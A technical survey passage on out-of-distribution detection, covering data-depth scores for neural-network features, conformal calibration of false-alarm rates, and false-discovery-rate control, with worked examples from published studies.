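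TRUSTED had an average AUROC of 97.0%, compared with 93.8% for the strongest earlier method, Mahalanobis depth on the last layer. Two scores that use only the classifier's output (its highest predicted probability and an "energy" computed from the raw outputs) reached about 90%. With thresholds set to catch 95% of OOD texts, TRUSTED wrongly flagged 15.4% of inliers, compared with 19.8% for Mahalanobis depth.

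It would be easy to credit the new depth function with the whole gain. The average AUROC for each combination of depth and layers suggests otherwise:

| Features used | Mahalanobis depth | IRW depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.8 | 92.6 |
| Raw class outputs | 71.7 | 82.4 |
| All layers, joined end to end | 90.4 | 96.1 |
| All layers, averaged | 81.2 | 97.0 |

On the last layer alone, Mahalanobis depth was better and raised far fewer false alarms than IRW depth, which flagged 37.8% of inliers at 95% detection. IRW depth won because it improved with more layers, whereas Mahalanobis depth got worse. Colombo and colleagues suggest that the features of combined layers are too far from Gaussian for Mahalanobis depth. Poor estimates of the covariance matrix could be another reason, at least when the layers are joined end to end, which makes the matrix very large.

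The averages also obscure cases where Mahalanobis depth did better than TRUSTED. TRUSTED led by 93.8% to 86.3% on one of the film-review datasets, but on the question dataset Mahalanobis depth scored 99.0% and TRUSTED 97.6%. At 95% detection on that dataset, TRUSTED flagged 12.2% of inliers, nearly three times as many as Mahalanobis depth did. Mahalanobis depth also overtook TRUSTED on RoBERTa after 10,000 training steps.

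Longer fine-tuning made detection worse for nearly every pairing of detector and encoder, although the classifiers showed no sign of overfitting. A developer who picks a checkpoint by classification accuracy alone may therefore end up with worse detection. The best detector can also differ from one checkpoint to another.

### A path through the layers as a curve

Averaging across layers discards their order. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) preserves this order by reducing each layer to one score and treating the sequence of scores as a curve. The idea comes from functional data analysis, the branch of statistics that studies whole curves. The scores of neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so an input may be unusual because of the shape of its curve even if each score is unremarkable.

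For each layer l and class y, they compute μ_{l,y}, the average feature vector of the training inputs in that class. The height of x's curve at layer l is

h_l(x) = Σ_y p_y(x) · ‖z_l‖ · cos(angle between z_l and μ_{l,y})

where p_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class y. The height is large when the features of x are long vectors that point the same way as those of its likely class. They divide each height by the largest value among the training inputs, so that all layers are on one scale. Finally, they multiply x's curve by the average training curve, layer by layer, and add up the products. A low total means OOD.

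This total is not a depth, because a curve twice as high as the average training curve at every layer gets twice that curve's score, and so counts as more normal than the average. Under a depth function, it would count as an outlier. The paper uses depth only to check whether class averages are good representatives. Dadalto and colleagues found that a class's average had a higher halfspace depth than any training image in the class. This is weak evidence, because ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, and with around a thousand features, nearly all of those images lie on the convex hull, where empirical halfspace depth is at its minimum.

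The experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with four OOD datasets: plants and animals from other classes, two sets of scenes, and textures. One baseline was KNN, the distance from an input's features to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training features. Another was ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before scoring the classifier's output. Mahalanobis distance was applied only to the penultimate layer.

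On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the curve method reached an average AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 93.0% for ReAct, 90.9% for KNN and 63.5% for Mahalanobis distance. With thresholds set to accept 95% of inliers, the curve method detected 74.5% of OOD images and ReAct detected 67.8%.

The advantage disappeared on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where the curve method scored 86.8%, behind Mahalanobis distance at 88.2% and ahead of KNN at 83.4%. Replacing the height formula with a Mahalanobis score for each layer raised the result to 88.8%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that variant detected 56.1% of OOD images, while IGEOOD, an earlier method based on information geometry, detected 58.8%.

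A smaller test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. The curve method averaged 96.8% over seven OOD datasets, against 94.4% for ReAct and 94.0% for KNN. Most of the gain came from easy cases such as house numbers. On CIFAR-100, which has similar-looking pictures but different classes, the curve method scored 89.4% and KNN 89.8%.

Treating the layer scores as an ordinary multivariate dataset gave worse results than using the penultimate layer's score alone. On a DenseNet-121 network, the average AUROC was 90.5% for the penultimate layer's score, 87.0% for a one-class support vector machine on the layer scores, and 80.1% for Mahalanobis distance. The curve method, using the same layer scores, reached 92.4%.

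### Lens depth with Fermat distance

Both methods so far compare an input with a cloud of features or with its average, which works best if each class forms a compact blob. A class may instead form a crescent, say because its images vary smoothly from one viewpoint to another. Nguyen and colleagues address this with lens depth, which needs only distances between points. Draw two random reference points X₁ and X₂, and draw a ball around each that just reaches the other. The balls overlap in a region shaped like a lens. The lens depth of x is the probability that x lies inside it:

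LD(x) = Pr( d(x, X₁) ≤ d(X₁, X₂) and d(x, X₂) ≤ d(X₁, X₂) )

Under straight-line distance, the empty space inside a crescent-shaped set of data counts as central. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the Fermat distance, which is the smallest total over all routes that hop between reference points, where each hop adds its length raised to a power α. With α = 3, a single hop of length 10 adds 1,000, while ten hops of length 1 add only 10 in total. The routes with the smallest totals therefore follow dense parts of the data and avoid gaps. With α = 1, the direct route between two reference points has the smallest total.

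An earlier version of this distance started every route at the reference point nearest to x and ignored how far away that point was. An input far outside the data would therefore have the same depth as its nearest reference point. Nguyen and colleagues add the distance from x to the first reference point, raised to the same power, and start the route at whichever reference point gives the smallest total. With this change, the depth falls to zero far from the data.

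Using a distance that follows the shape of the data does not by itself solve the problem of separate clusters. A point midway between two clusters is half a gap from each, while points in different clusters are a whole gap apart, so the midpoint lies in the lens of nearly every pair with one point in each cluster. If the clusters are equally large, those are half of all pairs, and the midpoint's depth is about 0.5. A larger α only increases the length of a whole gap relative to half a gap. Nguyen and colleagues found that pooling the classes gave unsatisfactory results, so they compute lens depth for each class separately and take the highest value.

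The first test used networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, with MNIST's handwritten digits as OOD images. Lens depth reached an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.943 for Euclidean distance to the nearest class average and a published 0.942 for Mahalanobis distance. A method that trains two additional generative models and compares their likelihoods scored 0.994.

With CIFAR-10 as the inlier data and photographs of house numbers as OOD images, lens depth scored 0.936. An ensemble of five networks scored 0.933, a difference within the variation between runs. KNN scored 0.926 on the same features as lens depth, but the original KNN paper reports 0.959 with its own network. Using the same features is the fairer way to compare lens depth with KNN, but an operator choosing a whole system would want to know why KNN did better with the other network's features.

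Lens depth takes more computation as the number of pairs of reference points grows. A class with 1,000 reference points has about 500,000 pairs, and the detector must compute depth for every class. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the number of points by grouping them and keeping only the centre of each group. They also built their networks with 25 features in the penultimate layer, instead of the 256 in the design they followed. They say the narrower layer did not affect accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, and they present the method as working on any trained classifier without altering it. But their experiments provide little evidence about accuracy or running time for an existing network with hundreds of features.

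### Depth as the loss of a classifier

In their 2025 paper, Castellanos and Mozharovskyi use classifiers to define depth. They train a small classifier to separate a single point x from the whole reference set, giving each side half the total weight. The best classifier in the permitted family has a low loss when x is an outlier and a high loss when x is central. With linear classifiers and a loss that counts errors, twice the lowest loss is exactly the halfspace depth, while other classifiers yield new depths.

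If the classifier is too flexible, it can separate any single point from the rest, which makes every depth zero. A support vector machine with a suitable penalty avoids this and can assign high depth to two separate clusters, even without class labels.

On Fashion-MNIST, Castellanos and Mozharovskyi used 1,000 pictures of sandals as reference data and logistic regression as the classifier. Flip-flops scored as central and high-heeled sandals as outlying. Because the classifier assigns one coefficient to each pixel, a person can see which parts of an image marked it as an outlier, such as the air cushion in the sole of a trainer.

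Castellanos and Mozharovskyi also compared several of these depths on nine small tabular datasets. The support vector machine version had the highest AUROC on four, and the local outlier factor had the highest on three. A version based on a small neural network scored 0.33 on one dataset, well below chance. Every new input requires a new classifier, so the approach suits a stream with one observation a day better than video from a car's camera. They leave deeper networks and harder datasets to future work.

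### Inputs that an attacker has altered

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make the classifier get it wrong. The change may push the features into a region where training inputs are rare, which a depth score can detect. Picot and colleagues (2023), in *A Halfspace-Mass Depth-Based Method for Adversarial Attack Detection*, built the detector HAMPER on halfspace-mass depth, which is the average share of the data in random halfspaces that contain x. Like IRW depth, it doesn't require a search for the worst direction. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) applies the same depth to manipulated text and lists, as one advantage over Mahalanobis distance, that it needs no covariance matrix.

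Picot and colleagues worked in a supervised setting, where a detector can learn from examples of attacks. They report that their detector's AUROC exceeded the best earlier method's by 13.1% on images of house numbers, 14.6% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on CIFAR-100.

An attacker who knows about the detector tries to make the classifier give a wrong answer and to make the features look typical of the wrong class. Many attacks use gradients to work out how to change each pixel. Halfspace-mass depth counts points on one side of a boundary, and a count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Picot and colleagues argue that this makes a direct attack on HAMPER harder.

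That obstacle is probably modest. The attacker can replace each jump with a steep, smooth curve, compute gradients for the smooth version, and check the result against the real detector. The attacker can also search by querying the detector repeatedly, which requires no gradients.

A detector's results against attackers who ignore it do not show how well it works against attackers who adapt to it. Two later detectors that do not use depth scores were tested against adaptive attacks. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) trains small auxiliary networks to refine the features and reports results against attackers with full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for abrupt changes between layers and includes attacks adapted to the detector. A depth-based alarm meant to stop attackers needs at least the same kind of test.

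### Comparisons, and thresholds without guarantees

The ranking of depth, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores depends heavily on the network. Switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by almost 25 points and lowered that of KNN by more than seven. The text encoders that Colombo and colleagues used date from 2018 and 2019, and the image networks in the other studies from 2020 or earlier. These studies justify including depth in a comparison but don't show which score works best on the features of a current vision or language model. An operator can find out by computing all three scores on the same features, across several checkpoints and kinds of OOD input.

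Even the best depth score needs a separately chosen threshold. Figures such as "74.5% caught at a 5% false-alarm rate" rely on a threshold that the researchers chose after seeing the test data's scores. That threshold may not suit another network, because the same depth may be common in one network and rare in another. It may also no longer fit the same network after further training, which changes the features and therefore the depths.

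To estimate the false-alarm rate fairly, the operator needs inliers that were not used to train the network or fit the depth. Training pulls the training inputs into tight clusters, and each training input also counts as a reference point when the detector computes that input's depth. New inliers tend to be more spread out, so a threshold set at the depth that 99% of training inputs exceed may flag far more than 1% of new inliers.

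## Turning a score into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate

The usual conformal method sets the threshold from reference inputs that were not used to fit the score. Its false-alarm guarantee requires only that these calibration inputs and the new inlier be exchangeable.

### The split conformal p-value

The simplest version, split conformal calibration, works as follows:

1. Divide the reference data at random into a fitting part and a calibration set of n inputs.
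2. Fit the nonconformity score s on the fitting part alone. If the score is a depth computed from a network's features, keep the calibration inputs out of the network's training as well.
3. Compute the scores s₁, …, sₙ of the calibration inputs.
4. For a new input x, compute p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s(x)) / (n + 1).
5. Flag x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept.

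Suppose the score is negative depth, the calibration set has 99 inputs, and two of them are no deeper than the new input. Then p = (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03, so the alarm flags the input at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.01.

A counting argument shows that the alarm flags an inlier with probability at most α. Let k be the largest whole number for which k/(n + 1) ≤ α, and put the n calibration scores and the new score s(x) in one list. The alarm flags x when at most k scores in the list, including s(x) itself, are at least as large as s(x). At most k entries of any list can meet this condition, because all the entries that meet it are at least as large as the smallest one that does, and at most k entries are that large. Since s was fitted on a separate part of the data, the same fixed function produces every score in the list, so exchangeable inputs give exchangeable scores. An inlier's score is therefore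 equally likely to be any of the n + 1 entries, and the chance of flagging it is at most k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If no scores tie, exactly k entries qualify and the false-alarm rate is exactly k/(n + 1). Ties can only lower it.

The operator can store a single threshold instead of recounting the calibration scores for every input, because flagging x when p(x) ≤ α is the same as flagging it when s(x) exceeds the k-th largest calibration score. With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, k is 5, so the alarm flags any input with a lower depth than the fifth-lowest calibration depth. Each new input then requires one evaluation of the score and one comparison.

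### Liu's depth rank and the sample that counts itself

Regina Liu proposed a similar rule in 1995 for control charts, which factories use to monitor production. In the form that Einmahl and colleagues give, the chart signals when

(number of reference points with lower depth than the new point) / n < α

In the example above, this fraction would be 2/99, or about 0.020, instead of 0.03. The two rules often give the same result. For example, with 99 reference points and α = 0.05, both flag the new point when at most four reference points have lower depth.

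Liu's rule and the conformal rule differ more when α is small. The "1 +" in the conformal formula counts the new input itself, so p is never zero. Suppose the depth function is known exactly, with n = 500 and α = 0.0027, a common choice in factories. Liu's rule signals if zero or one reference points have lower depth, which happens for 2 in 501 inliers, or 0.40%. The conformal rule signals only if none do, which happens for 1 in 501, or 0.20%. As n grows, both rates approach 0.27%, but only the conformal rate stays at or below it for every n.

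A bigger problem is that the true depth function is unknown, so in practice the same reference points both define the empirical depth and supply the ranking. With 100 Gaussian reference points in the plane, each has an empirical halfspace depth of at least 1/100, because every halfspace containing the point includes at least that one point. A new input outside the convex hull has depth zero, because some halfspace contains it but no reference points. It therefore ranks below all the reference points, and its p-value, even with the "+1", is just under 0.01 (1/101). As noted earlier, 8.8% of new inliers fall outside the hull in this case. An alarm intended to flag 1% of inliers would flag almost nine times as many, and in three dimensions nearly 22 times as many.

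Other scores can have the same asymmetry. In a nearest-neighbour score, each reference point is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. A kernel density estimate sums kernels centred on the reference points, so the estimate at each reference point includes the peak of its own kernel.

Splitting the data removes the asymmetry, because the fitting part contains neither the calibration inputs nor the new one. Full conformal calibration also avoids it, by treating all the points alike. The operator adds the new input to the n reference points and computes the depth of all n + 1 points relative to the enlarged set. The p-value p is the share of these points that are no deeper than the new input, counting the new input itself. Depth does not depend on the order of the data, so if the new input is an inlier, the n + 1 depths are exchangeable and the counting proof applies again.

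Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2011), in *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions*, describe this construction for any "conformity measure", a score for how well a point agrees with a distribution, and list data depth as an example. Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, use depth in a two-dimensional prediction problem.

Full calibration uses all the reference data both to fit the score and to calibrate it, which helps when data are scarce. But the operator has to recompute every score for each new input, which would be impractical for frames from a car's camera if the depth function is slow, as projection depth is. If a network supplies the features, the operator would also have to retrain it with each new input included. Split calibration avoids this recomputation but leaves less data for each step, and its p-values depend somewhat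 on how the data are split.

Lei and colleagues found a shortcut for kernel density estimates that computes the density only once, from the n reference points. The cut-off is the k-th lowest density among those points, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Flagging new inputs below this cut-off generally loses the finite-sample guarantee because of the asymmetry described above. Lowering the cut-off by (max K − min K)/(n·hᵈ) restores the guarantee, where h is the width of each bump, d is the dimension and K is the function that describes the bump's shape. This margin is about the height of one bump, so it weakens detection only slightly when many bumps overlap. If the points are so sparse that the bumps hardly overlap, the margin cancels nearly all the density at a reference point, and almost no input is flagged.

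### Tied depths and the smallest possible p-value

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a very low false-alarm rate α requires many calibration inputs. Adams, Berman and colleagues warn in *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025) that if α is below 1/(n + 1), the alarm never flags any input. An α of 0.0027 requires at least 370 calibration inputs, and one false alarm in 10,000 requires at least 9,999.

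Ties can make the smallest p-value much larger. Suppose the operator uses empirical halfspace depth, and Z of the n calibration inputs lie outside the hull of the fitting part. They all have depth zero. No new input can have a lower depth, so the smallest possible p-value is

(1 + Z) / (n + 1)

With 500 Gaussian fitting points in three dimensions, 6.5% of inliers fall outside the hull. That is about 65 of 999 calibration inputs, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.066. An alarm set at 5% then usually cannot sound, however far the new input is from the data.

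The problem quickly gets worse in higher dimensions. With 1,000 Gaussian fitting points in 20 dimensions, a typical new inlier lies about 4.5 standard deviations from the centre, but the farthest fitting point in the inlier's direction extends only about 3.2, so the inlier falls outside the hull. Since this happens to nearly every inlier, Z is close to n, and nearly every input has a p-value close to 1. The alarm stays within its false-alarm rate only because it never sounds.

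Adams and colleagues break ties at random. They use the "smoothed" p-value

p̃(x) = (number of calibration scores above s(x) + τ · (1 + number equal to s(x))) / (n + 1)

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. Smoothing makes the false-alarm rate exactly α, even with ties. But it can't tell apart inputs that the score treats as equal. In the three-dimensional example, an input with depth zero gets a p-value spread evenly between 0 and 0.066. At α = 0.05, the alarm flags it about 76% of the time, and whether a given distant outlier triggers the alarm depends on the draw of τ. If every calibration input has depth zero, the p-value is simply τ, and the alarm flags 5% of all inputs at random. Projection depth and the refined halfspace depth avoid the problem, because they rarely tie.

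### The false-alarm rate of one calibration set

The guarantee so far holds only on average over both the new input and the random choice of calibration set. Bates and colleagues illustrate why this may not satisfy a company that has paid for one expensive dataset and intends to use it for years. If many companies each calibrated an alarm with α = 0.05, their false-alarm rates would average at most 5%, but some companies would have a calibration set that gave them a rate above 5% for as long as they used it.

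If the scores have a continuous distribution, we know exactly how much the rate varies. The alarm flags inputs that score above the k-th largest calibration score, so its realised false-alarm rate is the share of all inliers beyond that score. The shares of inliers beyond each of the n calibration scores behave like n independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The realised rate is the k-th smallest of them, which follows a standard distribution:

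realised false-alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

When k = α(n + 1) is a whole number, the mean is α and the standard deviation is √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)).

At α = 0.05, the realised false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration inputs and 0.7 points with 999. With 99 inputs, about 44% of companies would have a realised rate above 5%, and about 9.5% would have one above 8%. With 999 inputs, fewer than one in a thousand would exceed 8%.

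The realised false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 1/√k relative to α, so its precision depends mainly on k, the number of calibration inputs beyond the threshold. With ten thousand calibration inputs and α = 0.001, only ten lie beyond the threshold, and the realised rate typically misses its target by about a third.

Experiments agree with this formula. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) divided about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they chose the threshold for α = 0.1 and measured the false-alarm rate on the remaining 520,000 or so images. They then fitted a Beta distribution to the 53 rates, and its parameters were very close to the predicted ones. In the simulations by Adams and colleagues, the standard deviation of the realised rate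 at α = 0.1 was 7, 5 and 3 percentage points with 16, 33 and 83 calibration inputs, compared with 7.1, 5.1 and 3.3 from the formula.

An operator can guard against an unlucky calibration set by using a stricter cut-off. With 99 calibration inputs, the Beta formula shows that an operator who wants at least 90% confidence that the realised false-alarm rate is no higher than 5% should flag only inputs with p ≤ 0.02. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2%, but the alarm misses more OOD inputs. With 999 calibration inputs, a cut-off of 0.041 is enough, so the same confidence requires a much smaller reduction from 0.05.

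This calculation applies to one cut-off that the operator fixes in advance. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the guarantee holds at all cut-offs at once. They call this calibration-conditional validity. An operator can then try several cut-offs on the same calibration set without losing the guarantee, but the adjustment reduces power further.

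### Corrected benchmark scores

Benchmark results vary with the sample in the same way, because researchers estimate a detector's false-positive rate from a finite set of inlier test images. Novello and colleagues apply the correction of Bates and colleagues, replacing the observed false-positive rate at every threshold with an upper bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate lies below the bound at all thresholds simultaneously. They use the corrected rates to compute a "conformal AUROC" and also correct the false-positive rate at 95% power.

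Novello and colleagues compared three formulas for the bound that hold for any sample size and found that one based on Monte Carlo simulation was the tightest. They used it to re-evaluate 18 detectors from the OpenOOD benchmark at δ = 0.01. Most AUROCs fell by one to two points. For instance, a nearest-neighbour detector went from 90.7% to 89.7% on OOD images resembling CIFAR-10, and a Mahalanobis detector from 58.8% to 56.9% on images resembling CIFAR-100.

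These corrections are larger than many of the differences that researchers report as progress. On the easier OOD images for CIFAR-10, the two best detectors were only 0.04 points apart, and the correction lowered each result by about 0.9. Some of these differences may still be real, because every detector was tested on the same inlier images. An easy sample would have improved all their results, so the difference between two detectors can be more reliable than either result alone. Testing the difference would require a paired comparison.

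On ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets, the corrections were generally larger and varied more, because many of its test sets are small. Novello and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust rankings of anomaly detectors. The correction accounts only for the sampling of inliers. The power on the vertical axis is still estimated from a finite set of OOD images, limited to the kinds the benchmark includes.

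### Three other nonconformity scores

Every score gets the same false-alarm guarantee, so the choice between depth and its alternatives depends on statistical power, how much computation each score needs, and the type of data.

In *iDECODe*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues score an image by a network's squared error in predicting a transformation applied to it. They train the network on inliers, using transformations such as a 90-degree rotation combined with a slight change of scale and a shift of the corners. A network trained on upright cats should predict a cat's rotation fairly accurately, but may fail on an unfamiliar object. Because a single transformation gives a noisy score, they sum the errors over several random ones. They draw new transformations independently for each calibration and test image, which keeps the scores exchangeable.

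With CIFAR-10 as the inlier data and house numbers as OOD images, the AUROC was 92.9% with one transformation, 95.7% with five and 96.5% with 20. On CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like CIFAR-10, it was 79.9% with 20 transformations, compared with 83.1% for the classifier's highest predicted probability. The AUROC was 99.97% on one set of scene photographs but only 87.9% on another. Given such a large gap, the network may have reacted to how the images had been resized rather than to what they show.

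Kaur and colleagues also report that the one-transformation score had an AUROC of 92.86% both before and after conformal calibration. We should expect this, because the p-value preserves the order of the scores apart from creating some ties. Calibration gives the threshold a known false-alarm rate but does not improve the ranking.

In another experiment, on sound recordings, the average AUROC was 60.1%, compared with 55.3% for the highest predicted probability, so neither score was much better than chance. The calibration set had 75 recordings, 15 from each of five classes. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/76, or about 0.013, so an alarm set at 1% could never go off.

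Adams and colleagues score whole curves, such as a sensor's readings over time. Two curves may have the same peak at different times, or different peaks at the same time. To separate these differences, they first convert each curve f to q, the square root of the size of its slope, with the slope's sign. They then stretch and compress the time axis of one curve, using a function γ, until it matches the other as closely as possible:

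- amplitude distance = the smallest value of ‖q₁ − (q₂∘γ)·√γ′‖ over all γ
- phase distance = arccos( ∫ √γ′(t) dt ) for the γ that gives the best match

The amplitude distance measures what still differs after alignment, and the phase distance measures how much stretching was needed to align the curves. The score compares each curve with an average curve from the fitting part, rescales both distances by their range in the fitting part, and takes their mean. Because the score uses slopes, it cannot detect a curve that has only moved up or down, so Adams and colleagues suggest adding a third term for vertical shifts when such shifts matter.

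In their simulations, the inliers were single humps of varying height and position. The outliers were narrower humps or double humps of similar height. The following table gives the percentage of curves that each alarm flagged at α = 10%, averaged over 500 reference sets. Each set had 100 curves, 33 of which were used for calibration.

| Score | Inliers | Narrow humps | Double humps |
|---|---|---|---|
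| Elastic distances | 10.5 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Largest scaled deviation from the mean curve | 10.1 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| One Gaussian on two principal components | 10.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Two Gaussians on three principal components | 10.1 | 10.0 | 75.9 |

All four alarms have a false-alarm rate close to 10%, but their power ranges from 0 to 100%. The alarm in the third row in effect used Mahalanobis depth on two summary numbers per curve, because ranking points by the density of a single Gaussian gives the same order as Mahalanobis depth. It never flagged a double hump, which is worse than flagging at random. The two numbers apparently did not capture what made the double humps unusual. Adams and colleagues designed the outliers to differ only in shape, which suits their score, so the table overstates the score's advantage for other kinds of outlier.

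When outliers are rare, many alarms can be false even if the detector has high power. In another simulation, 5 of every 100 new curves were double humps. At α = 5%, a detector that catches all five also flags nearly five of the 95 inliers on average, so about half of its alarms are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of false alarms when an operator tests many inputs together.

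The third alternative is closer to depth. *Conformal robust set estimation* (Cholaquidis, Joly and Moreno, 2026) scores a point by its half-mass radius, the radius of the smallest ball around it that contains more than half of the reference points. With n reference points, this is the distance to the k-th nearest one, where k is the smallest whole number greater than n/2. Like lens depth, the score uses only distances between points, so it also works for objects such as curves or texts that have a distance but no coordinates. It keeps growing as a point moves away from the data, so it doesn't get stuck at a maximum outside the hull.

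Like most depths, the half-mass radius can treat an empty region between clusters as central. For the two Gaussian clusters centred at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), a ball around the origin reaches half the data at a radius of about 5.1. A ball around the centre of the right-hand cluster has to include nearly all of that cluster and a little of the other, which requires a radius of about 5.3. The nearly empty origin therefore counts as slightly more central than the middle of either cluster. A nearest-neighbour score with a small k or a density estimate would avoid this. Lei and colleagues point out that accepting the points of highest density also gives the smallest region that holds a given share of the inliers. However, density is very hard to estimate in many dimensions, and a bad estimate loses that advantage even though the alarm stays valid.

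### Outliers hidden in the reference data

The conformal guarantee assumes that the calibration inputs are inliers. Adams and colleagues note that if some are outliers, the data are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer applies. They still suggest a leave-one-out version, without a guarantee, as a practical tool for an analyst who has only one dataset and wants to find its most unusual members. It treats each observation in turn as the new one and randomly splits the rest into a fitting set and a calibration set.

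The false-alarm rate cannot rise by much, however. Cholaquidis and colleagues show that if each reference input has probability η of coming from an arbitrary contaminating distribution, the false-alarm rate for genuine inliers is at most α/(1 − η). The alarm is valid for the contaminated mixture, so it flags a random draw from the mixture with probability at most α. Genuine inliers make up a share 1 − η of those draws, so 1 − η times their false-alarm rate is also at most α. With 5% contamination and α = 0.05, the bound is 5.3%.

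The false-alarm rate gets that high only if the contaminating inputs look more normal than the inliers. Usually they look stranger, which lowers the detector's power instead. Suppose 5 of 99 calibration inputs are images from a failing camera and score higher than all the inliers. A new image from a camera with the same fault may score higher than the 94 inliers but lower than those five. Its p-value is then (1 + 5)/100 = 0.06, so an alarm set at 5% misses it. The alarm also never flags an inlier, so an operator who monitors only false alarms would see no problem.

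Contamination in the fitting part instead distorts the score itself, as it did for Mahalanobis depth on the simulated production line. The half-mass radius resists this well. If 10% of the fitting data are contaminated, Cholaquidis and colleagues' bounds imply that the radius at any point stays between the radii of balls centred there that hold 44.4% and 55.6% of the clean distribution, wherever the contaminating points lie. A nearest-neighbour score with k = 5 lacks this protection, because five bad inputs close together are enough to make the area around them look normal.

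A robust score does not protect against contamination in the calibration set and can make its effect worse. The better the score separates OOD inputs from genuine ones, the more reliably the contaminating inputs rank highest in the calibration set, where they raise the p-values of similar inputs later. The remedy is to have a person inspect the highest-scoring calibration inputs and remove any that are definitely OOD. Removing high scorers automatically is risky. If all 99 calibration inputs are genuine and the operator deletes the five with the highest scores, an alarm set at 5% will have an average false-alarm rate of 9%.

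## Testing many inputs at once

Suppose a bank screens 10,000 card payments overnight, ten of which are fraudulent, and its detector flags nine of those ten (90% power). At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 ordinary payments. Fewer than 2% of the alerts are then for fraudulent payments, even though the false-alarm rate is no higher than promised.

If a share π₀ of the inputs are inliers, the false share of the alerts is roughly

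π₀α / (π₀α + (1 − π₀) · power)

When OOD inputs are rare, this is close to 1 unless α is also very small. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that lowering α alone also suppresses genuine anomalies and still gives little information about the quality of the alerts. At α = 0.001, the bank flags about ten ordinary payments a night. If there are ten frauds and the alarm still catches nine, about half the alerts are false. If there are 100 frauds and it catches 90, only about 10% are false. The bank doesn't know in advance which kind of night it will have, so it cannot choose one cut-off that suits both.

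### The false discovery rate and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of inliers among the flagged inputs. If the alarm flags R inputs in a batch, V of which are inliers, then

FDR = E[ V / max(R, 1) ]

Because of the maximum, a batch without alerts counts as zero. The FDR is an average over batches, so any single batch can have a higher share of false alerts. In a batch with no OOD inputs, even one alert makes that share 100%, so the FDR equals the probability of at least one alert. If the FDR is at most 0.1, a fraud-free night has at most a 10% chance of producing any alerts.

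Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard way to control the FDR in 1995. For m inputs and a target α, it works as follows:

1. Compute a p-value for every input.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₘ₎.
3. Find the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m.
4. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, flag nothing.

With ten inputs and a target of 0.1, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.10. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.024, 0.027, 0.09, 0.21, 0.38, 0.45, 0.62, 0.77 and 0.93. The second p-value exceeds its limit of 0.02, but the third is below its limit of 0.03 and all later ones exceed theirs, so k = 3 and the procedure flags the first three inputs.

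Suppose the operator tests m inputs and flags the R inputs with p-values of t or less. At most about mt of the flagged inputs would be inliers, so mt/R is a cautious estimate of the share of false flags. The procedure picks the largest t for which this estimate is at most α. The cut-off is therefore higher on nights with more frauds.

It also means that the decision about one input depends on the others in its batch. The input with p = 0.024 would not have been flagged if the third p-value had been 0.04. A bank can wait for a full batch, but a car has to test each sign as it appears. Online versions of the procedure handle inputs one at a time, though Hennhöfer and colleagues note that they are more conservative because they cannot use later p-values.

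### Why sharing one calibration set is safe here

Conformal p-values are not independent, because the operator ranks every new input against the same calibration scores. If the calibration set contains few unusual inliers, every new input gets a smaller p-value than it otherwise would. Bates and colleagues show that, when no scores are tied, the p-values of any two inliers have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration inputs. The correlation is about 0.001 when n is 999.

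Even such a small correlation can invalidate a test that combines evidence from many inputs. Fisher's combination test checks whether a batch contains any outliers by comparing −2 Σ log pᵢ with its distribution for independent p-values. When m inliers share a calibration set of n inputs, the variance of this sum is 1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2) times its value under independence, or about four times when m = 3n. Bates and colleagues calculate that, at this ratio and in large samples, a Fisher test set at 5% raises a false alarm in 20.5% of all-inlier batches. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%.

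The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates the dependence between the p-values because it is positive. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have positive regression dependence on the inliers, meaning that learning that one inlier has a larger p-value never makes it less likely that the other p-values are large. This dependence comes from the shared calibration set. A large p-value for an inlier suggests that many calibration scores are high, and high calibration scores raise every p-value in the batch. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli had already proved that the procedure controls the FDR under this form of dependence.

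Batches without OOD inputs give some intuition for the theorem. Every alert in such a batch is false, so the false share is 100% whether there is one alert or five, and only the chance of at least one alert matters. Positive dependence makes false alerts cluster, which leaves more batches with none. Negative dependence could instead spread them out, one to a batch, so that many more batches contain a false alert.

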